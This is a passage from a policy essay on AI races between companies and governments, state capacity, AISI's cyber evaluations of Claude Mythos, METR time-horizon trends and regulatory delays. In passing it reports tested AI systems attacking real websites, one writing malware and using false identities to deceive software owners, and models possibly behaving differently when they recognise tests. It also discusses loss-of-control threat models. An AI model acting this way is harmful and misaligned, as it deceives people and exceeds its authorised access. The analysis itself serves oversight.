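The most direct test of a safety promise would be whether a company keeps holding back a model that has crossed one of its own danger thresholds, even after a competitor releases something just as good and the company loses customers. Mythos isn't quite such a case, because Anthropic still shared it with large technology companies and got a lot of publicity. OpenAI's pause in training isn't quite one either, because it came after a breach that had already embarrassed the company.

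If a company loosened a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics. Under SB 53, the company would have to publish its reasons for the change, so outsiders could compare its date with that of the release.

Researchers could also compare the six signatories with Microsoft and Amazon in a year or two. If all eight have similar auditors and board committees by then, the accord probably made little difference. New York's law takes effect partway through this period, though, so it will be harder to tell whether the companies changed because of the accord or the law.

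## Are governments outside the competition or part of it?

If Congress made every frontier company test its models for three months before release, OpenAI and Google would be delayed equally, so neither would fall behind the other. But Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, would gain three months on both. Congress could ban Moonshot's models from the American market, and the EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. A sales ban wouldn't change how Moonshot trains its models, though, and a criminal in another country could still download the weights and use them to attack an American hospital.

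The claim that only governments can restrain the race therefore depends on how governments treat each other. If they compete much as companies do, a government may drop a safety rule for the same reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Governments have more reason than companies to avoid accidents. A company can leave strangers to bear most of the harm it causes, but many of those strangers can vote against the government, which also has to pay for the hospitals and police that deal with the damage. This incentive is much weaker for harm abroad. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so an American government that counted only its own citizens would ignore most of the possible victims of a worldwide disaster.

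### How the large powers behave

The Trump administration openly describes AI as a race, and it titled its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In September 2026, after Amodei and others had called for a slowdown, Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was leading China and would continue to do so (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A company's chief executive might respond in much the same way to a rival's proposal to slow down.

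European governments compete more for growth than for military power. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres. The EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. The sums aren't strictly comparable, since computing centres cost more than enforcement staff. But Chatham House describes a general European shift from safety towards competitiveness, driven by industry pressure and fear of an American backlash.

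China's policy is harder to interpret. By 2024, Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent loss of human control over AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping asked for shared rules and technical standards. China also used the conference to form AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026), so it was looking for customers and allies as well as safety. Earlier that year, a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026).

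All these governments compete over AI, but a country can want better factories, drones and chatbots without racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in such a race, because they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Chinese companies also give away the weights of some of their best models, which would be odd if China were trying to monopolise the technology.

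The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in this race either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Still, public behaviour is weak evidence of whether a government has a secret programme, and a Chinese government that isn't racing today could start if it became convinced the Americans were racing.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the argument for racing to build superintelligence using its own assumptions. They say the argument works only if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and if states understand this and care above all about their own survival. If the advantage were small, a state could tolerate coming second, and if other states hadn't noticed the advantage, it would have no rival to race against.

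The advantage also has to appear suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it. And it has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the United States would hardly dare to use its new power while China could still destroy an American city in retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman then argue that these assumptions make war more likely. Chinese leaders who expected an American project to leave them defenceless might attack its data centres before it finished, using a cyberattack or conventional missiles in the hope of avoiding a nuclear response. The United States would be safe from this if Chinese leaders didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't need to race. The United States could try to hide the project, but satellites can see data centres of that size. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race was so close that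 neither side had time to spare for safety.

Better security wouldn't remove the danger. It could stop Chinese spies from stealing the American model and erasing the lead, but China would then have a stronger reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control of the AI worse. An AI that could overpower China's armed forces could probably overpower America's too. A sudden jump in ability would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods for controlling it, and a race would encourage them to skip some of the work. Even if they kept control, a few people inside the winning country would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

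Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma between hasty companies, where each did better by hurrying whatever its rival did. These are one state's payoffs in their example, rearranged because their own table lists the other player's payoff first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
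|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The state should hold back whenever *p* is greater than one in nine, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

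But the result depends on the numbers. If being left behind were worth −50 rather than 0, the state would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the state would race whatever its rival did, making the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman can rule out the 12 because they assume that leaders put survival first, and a reliable agreement threatens nobody's survival. A leader who also wanted wealth or dominance, as Trump's language suggests he does, might accept some risk of disaster to get them.

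They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They take this condition from arms control research, which finds a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Treaties therefore work best for weapons that look different from civilian products and aren't mixed in with the rest of the economy.

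In 2024 it was easier to believe that an inspector could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary product development. Companies now use their general-purpose models both to sell coding agents and to speed up their own AI research, often in the same kinds of data centres, so the two might look alike to an inspector. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

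### Losing, fighting or losing control

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, reach a similar conclusion but rely less on the assumption that states act rationally. They see three dangers for a country that races: its rival may win, the race may cause a war, or AI may escape human control.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would deliberately attack a rival's data centres. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. That could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

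War could also start through misjudgement. Officials can count missiles and aircraft, but they cannot reliably measure AI capability, so each side might expect to win. If officials feared that a rival's AI could find their submarines or shoot down their missiles, they might fire sooner in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state might let a computer decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for this. China claims Taiwan, and war there is already possible. An AI race would add to the tension because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

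Fear of superintelligence would be enough to create these dangers, even if the technology didn't work as predicted. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. If he's right, governments that believe him have less reason to attack or race, but the risk of war remains if governments don't believe him.

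On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues mostly extend the argument about companies to states, but they add that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. They don't estimate how likely any of this is. They show fairly well that racing has drawbacks its supporters tend to leave out, but not that these are greater than the drawbacks of coming second.

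### The case for staying ahead

Aschenbrenner thought a lead would make the world safer. He argued that if the United States were well ahead, it could give up part of its lead to spend extra time making its systems safe, and could then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength, but that a country only just ahead could do neither.

One-sided restraint might also put a less careful government in charge. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, however China's attempt turns out. A government that cares only about national survival will build the system, since 10% is less than 20%. But if an agreement cut the chance of China going ahead to 5%, the same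 government would stop. So the example supports racing only when no credible agreement is possible.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more practical version of the argument after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is fairly persuasive for cyber defence, because a defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before an attacker with a weaker one discovers them. Mythos gave American companies a head start of a few months.

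The weak point in the idea of using a lead in AI to make time for safety is that governments might never give up any of that lead. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was small in 2026, and a country six months ahead that paused for three would probably feel it couldn't risk pausing again. Trump's June order did allow officials to test some models for up to 30 days, so he was willing to give up a little of the lead, but only if companies volunteered.

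Trying to stay ahead can also make negotiation harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. A country short of chips might be more willing to accept a limit that applies to everyone, but it might equally suspect that the limit was meant to keep it in second place.

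### What governments have put in writing

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They settled more of the details in Washington that September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical statements the two governments published, which set up both a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

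If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, as models broke into other outside systems that summer, American officials could use the channel to tell Beijing it was an accident before anyone retaliated. But neither government has to tell the other anything, and the channel doesn't limit what either may build.

The November talks produced less in writing. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination to keep the technology under human control. China's official account of their meeting doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. In 2024, Xi and Joe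 Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

The British proposal is broader. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
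- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail. On the day of Burnham's announcement, AISI said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The fourth guardrail is also hard to combine with open weights.

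Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the compact will matter little unless the United States and China join. Trump's speech in Shenzhen was not encouraging. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That is understandable for a country that wants American investment, but if every government waits for an agreement before passing a law, companies can go a long time without being bound by either.

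Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have a longer diplomatic history. Governments have discussed them at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and a formal group of experts has met since 2017. In 2023 governments asked this group to draft elements of an agreement, but left open whether the agreement would be binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

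| Initiative | In an official text | Only said, proposed or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| US–China summit, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What they will tell each other |
| US–China talks, November 2026 | No specific AI safety mechanism | Human involvement in major military operations |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal | Agreement by any other country |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | A mandate to draft elements of an agreement | Whether the agreement will be binding |

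None of these texts is a treaty that limits frontier AI, but they show that rivals can reach agreements even while one restricts the other's access to chips. So far the rivals have agreed mainly to talk, which doesn't require either to give up any capability.

### What the nuclear precedent suggests

Nuclear arms control also began with talking. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed to limit some of their missiles, but relied mostly on satellites to check compliance. They did not agree to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites until 1987, when they signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under that treaty, and the Americans more than 800.

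This is the best evidence that governments can restrain a race they are part of. The two countries distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, and they accepted real losses. But 24 years passed between the hotline and the inspectors, and the AI incident channel is only a few months old. Chatham House argues that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to secret model weights and training processes. MIRI's researchers propose checks on chips and data centres, which could avoid some of this problem because inspectors could measure computing power without reading the weights.

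The Cold War also offers a precedent for a less demanding form of cooperation. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviets about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Neither country wanted the other's weapons to go off by accident. Similarly, no government gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so safety methods could be worth sharing even during a race. Sharing them is harder, though, because methods for controlling a model can also make it more useful, which a permissive action link didn't do for a bomb.

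### States without frontier companies

Most countries have no company developing frontier AI, so they have little to lose directly from strict rules. Chatham House still finds that many of these countries worry more about getting access to AI than about restraining it, and that this has made them less interested in strict governance. A country that depends on American models and chips has good reason to avoid antagonizing the US government.

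Some governments still have considerable leverage. A Taiwanese company makes many of the most advanced chips, and a Dutch one makes the machines that print them. If both governments made safety checks a condition of sale, they could influence every frontier company. They would be reluctant to do so against American wishes, because both rely on the United States for their defence. Large markets also provide leverage. The EU can fine any company that sells there, although Chatham House finds that other countries haven't copied its AI rules as they copied some earlier ones.

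Expertise may be easier to use. Britain has offered AISI's help to other countries and put another £500 million into AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. A small country that cannot afford its own laboratory could use such tests to decide which models its hospitals should buy. Britain has also presented itself as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). That role is plausible because Britain hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters but isn't a serious contender for dominance, though it is an ally of one of the two countries it wants to bring together.

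Smaller states can prepare for a crisis too. Chatham House (2026) recommends back-channels between diplomats and networks of experts, modelled on Cold War "red phones". It says a durable governance system may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. If so, having a draft agreement and a list of people to call already prepared could matter more than issuing another declaration.

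### What would settle it

The most convincing evidence that governments can stand outside the competition would be a verified limit that requires both sides to give something up. For example, the United States and China might agree to delay any training run above a certain size until inspectors from both countries had checked its safeguards. If each then delayed a run it badly wanted, and kept the agreement when its rival seemed about to catch up, it would be hard to argue that states are just larger versions of competing companies.

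Smaller tests will come sooner. One is whether either government uses the incident channel to report an accident its rival wouldn't otherwise have discovered. Reporting it would be embarrassing but wouldn't require giving up any capability, so a government that won't do this is unlikely to admit inspectors. Another is whether the Manchester Compact ends up including independent checks on American and Chinese companies, or only a sentence about human control.

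If a government suspended a binding safety rule soon after a foreign rival released a better model, and cited the rival as its reason, that would be evidence that governments are part of the competition. The United States has come close by citing China when it resisted new rules, but it had no binding federal limit on frontier models to suspend.

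## Can governments know enough and act in time?

Even a government with no rivals could manage AI badly if it misunderstood the models or acted too late. Avoiding these failures takes state capacity, the practical ability to learn what is happening, make decisions and carry them out. So far governments have been better at learning than at deciding. In April 2026 British officials published detailed test results for a new model within a week of its announcement, but legislatures usually take years to pass rules for such models, and some have postponed the rules after passing them.

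### Money, staff and powers

The AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and companies let it test leading models before release. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, and its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

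CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, CAISI got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, though a company might well prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator.

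The EU's AI Office has strong powers but few staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that don't comply. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That is fairly quick for a new regulator, though requesting documents is easier than assessing them.

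The companies work with far larger sums. CAISI's annual budget would cover about six hours of the loss that OpenAI projected for 2026, and AISI's wouldn't pay to build even one leading model from scratch. But testers don't need as much money as developers. The size of their budgets matters less than whether they can hire people who understand the models and afford enough computation to test them properly.

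Governments find it hard to hire AI specialists. AISI's staff, apart from its senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there, according to the New York Times story in The Star. Some call it a "tour of duty". AISI's record suggests that interesting work and early access to models can make up for a lot of lost pay, at least for a few years. Other public bodies don't have those attractions. In April 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies struggled to recruit specialists who could assess contractors' AI proposals, according to *The Cost of Staying Ahead* (City Zero, 2026).

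### How AISI tested Mythos

AISI has no legal right to examine a model. It received Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic agreed to share it, and was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI had early access, so the work probably took longer than six days. AISI had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models.

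AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level challenges. Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to chain many steps together. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to go from scouting the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

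Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker doesn't need a high success rate, because most failed attempts use up only some computing time. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

Mythos couldn't finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this result revealed little about the model's ability to attack such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers. The warning proved justified a month later, when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos that finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

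The April test gave governments an assessment from people who didn't profit from the model's reputation. It had less influence on what happened to the model, because Anthropic had already decided not to release it publicly and AISI couldn't have stopped a release.

### Why cheap tests understate the danger

AISI found another problem with its own methods that July. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or short chunks of text, a model can read and write during a long task, because tokens cost money. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. When researchers raised the limit to 50 million, the models had the same chance of completing tasks that would take 14 hours.

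Longer tasks need more tokens, so a model with a fixed token budget runs out on the longest and hardest tasks first, and testers may conclude that it can't do them. In AISI's tests, for example, no model finished the task The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so testing with a small budget underestimates the newest models most and makes progress look slower than it is.

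Extra tokens don't keep improving results on every subject. On a set of health questions, they soon stopped helping. They help most when a model can check its own work, as a hacker can by testing an exploit.

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". According to AISI, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a single attempt at a billion-token task would cost $5,000, and ten attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost $2.5 million, a quarter of CAISI's annual budget. Token prices are falling, but the tasks worth testing are also getting longer.

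### What the tests can't establish

No test can prove a model safe, because a model that fails at a dangerous task might have succeeded with more tokens or better instructions, and a slightly newer version might succeed anyway.

Even when a model succeeds in a test, it is hard to tell how much risk it poses in the real world. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. AISI plans to build simulations with active monitoring, which should help answer that question.

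AISI's researchers also don't learn how companies train their models, so they have to judge a model mostly by its behaviour. This is a serious limitation if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a possibility AISI is studying.

Outsiders can get deeper access, but they may not be free to share what they learn. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern in a race, but a legislator who reads the published version has to take METR's word for the most important parts. A regulator with the AI Office's powers could demand the documents and keep them confidential.

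Testing can itself cause accidents. In July 2026, 10 of the 122 AI systems that AISI was evaluating targeted real websites because AISI had given them unrestricted internet access, according to Eastern Eye. One wrote malicious software and used false identities to try to persuade software owners to install it. None of the attempts caused real harm. AISI admitted that it should have supervised the systems more closely and suspended further tests of Mythos. Government testers had made much the same mistake as the companies, and because of the suspension they learned less about one of the models they most needed to understand.

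Governments can find some dangers without special access to AI systems. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) recounts how GAO investigators posed as would-be attackers and tested four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. All four helped them make usable plans for bombing a target and attacking the power grid, each time in less than 12 hours. So a shortage of AI specialists doesn't fully excuse governments for not knowing how well the safeguards on public products work.

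### A hundredfold in two years

METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The best public models could reach time horizons of up to 27 hours.

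Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law and bring it into force. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times in those two years, a roughly 100-fold increase. Models that could do 27-hour tasks when lawmakers started drafting would be able to do tasks of about 2,700 hours by the time the law applied, which is roughly 16 months of full-time work for one person.

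The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months the following February, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | About 100 times |
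| 4.7 months | 5.1 | About 34 times |
| 8 months | 3 | 8 times |

Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI didn't know whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

METR's doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of the past. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would still put two-year growth anywhere from about 67 to 170 times. The horizons themselves were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if all of them were wrong by the same factor, the growth rate wouldn't change.

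An AI system that can complete tasks a hundred times as long also isn't necessarily a hundred times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed the easier range some time ago, so this is more a reason to be careful with the older part of the trend than to expect a slowdown now.

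METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes long projects hard. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Models did worse when METR added tasks that need judgement. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

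The gap may be even larger in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times longer than in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than in Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than projected.

The hundredfold figure is therefore a reasonable extrapolation of test results but a poor measure of danger. Lawmakers don't really need it, because the cyber test results alone show that AI can advance faster than legislation. In about a year, the success rate on expert-level challenges rose from zero for every model to 73%. A legislature that began work on a two-year bill in early 2025 would have been only halfway through when Mythos arrived.

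### Rules that aged

California's Senate Bill 1047 shows how a definition can become outdated. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

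Three months after the veto, DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so the total cost was higher, but the run was far below both of the bill's thresholds. The bill would therefore not have covered the model that caused the most alarm in Washington that winter.

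The threshold would still cover the leading models, which now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A law that covers most of the strongest models has some use even if it misses a cheap imitator. From 2027, a state agency could also have changed the bill's computing threshold, although the $100 million cost threshold would have changed only with inflation. California's next attempt, SB 53, dropped the training-cost test and applies its stricter duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

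The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | August 2026 | December 2027 |
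| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The new dates appear in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The postponed rules cover ordinary uses of AI, while the rules for frontier models stayed on schedule, so the postponements are weaker evidence about Europe's handling of catastrophic risk than critics sometimes suggest. The delay was partly administrative, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But European politicians were also worried about competitiveness, which would be a reason to delay even if the standards were ready.

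A gap in the Act may matter more than the postponements. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawmakers had assumed that a model becomes dangerous mainly when people start using it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post.

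Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had a bipartisan bill on safety testing drafted in April 2026, the month of the Mythos announcement. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that five months later it had stalled, along with dozens of others. Members of Congress had enough information and a text to vote on, but they disagreed about whether to regulate, and more testers wouldn't have resolved that disagreement.

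### Can officials move faster than legislatures?

Lawmakers can leave some details to officials. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, as long as neither the Parliament nor the member states object within a few months. It can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from a panel of scientists. American officials can revise the classified benchmark behind Trump's June order as models improve.

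This answers much of the objection that definitions go out of date. It works less well when the officials aren't in place. The Commission appointed the 60 scientists on its panel only in June 2026, nearly two years after the Act became law. Agencies can also be slow. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 and never finished it. That same year, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so American agencies now have to be more careful about stretching an old law to fit a new technology.

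Governments can act quickly in an emergency. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Italy's data protection authority also acted quickly on AI, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, less than two weeks after a leak of ChatGPT users' information. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes the authority had asked for.

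In both cases, an agency already had the legal power to act and knew whom to order. But each agency acted only after something had gone wrong. Regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after one crashed in Indonesia, and five months later another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Waiting for an accident is a bad approach if the first one could be a catastrophe.

An emergency order also can't withdraw a model once anyone can download it. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and was about as good at narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. So officials who find a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model may have about four months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That is enough time to test the model,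 warn hospitals and banks and help them repair their systems, but far too little to pass most laws. A government that hasn't already given its officials the powers they need will probably have to ask the company for help.

### What would show that governments can keep up

The most persuasive evidence would be a case where government testers found a serious danger the developer had missed, and the company delayed or changed the release as a result. AISI has partly met this standard by finding gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and companies have strengthened their systems in response. But its testing of Mythos largely confirmed what Anthropic had already announced.

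The next serious accident in Europe will test the AI Office. Its staff of 36 may be enough if they hear about the accident promptly from the company, get the records they ask for and order a change before the company releases its next model. The office's strong legal powers will have made little difference if staff learn of the accident from another blog post.

Speed is easier to measure. Researchers could record when testers first find a dangerous ability, when a binding rule or order first covers it, and when an open-weight model first has it. Governments would be keeping up if the rule usually came before the open-weight model. They would be falling behind if the Commission left its compute threshold unchanged long after models below the threshold had matched those above it, or if criminals used a model for an attack that official testers had recently judged it incapable of.

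## Can governments be trusted with power over advanced AI?

A government that understands AI and acts quickly can still misuse its power. Officials might punish critics, let the companies they oversee write the rules, or hide test results that embarrass the president. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from the United States. The most serious case is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

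### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. The terms of use for these agencies allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see how the defence department used Claude, and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it. While these limits were in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

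In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. American agencies can already buy some personal data without a warrant, and a model could combine it into profiles of millions of people.

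On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to let the military exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, and the government acted within hours of the deadline.

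| Measure | What it meant | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
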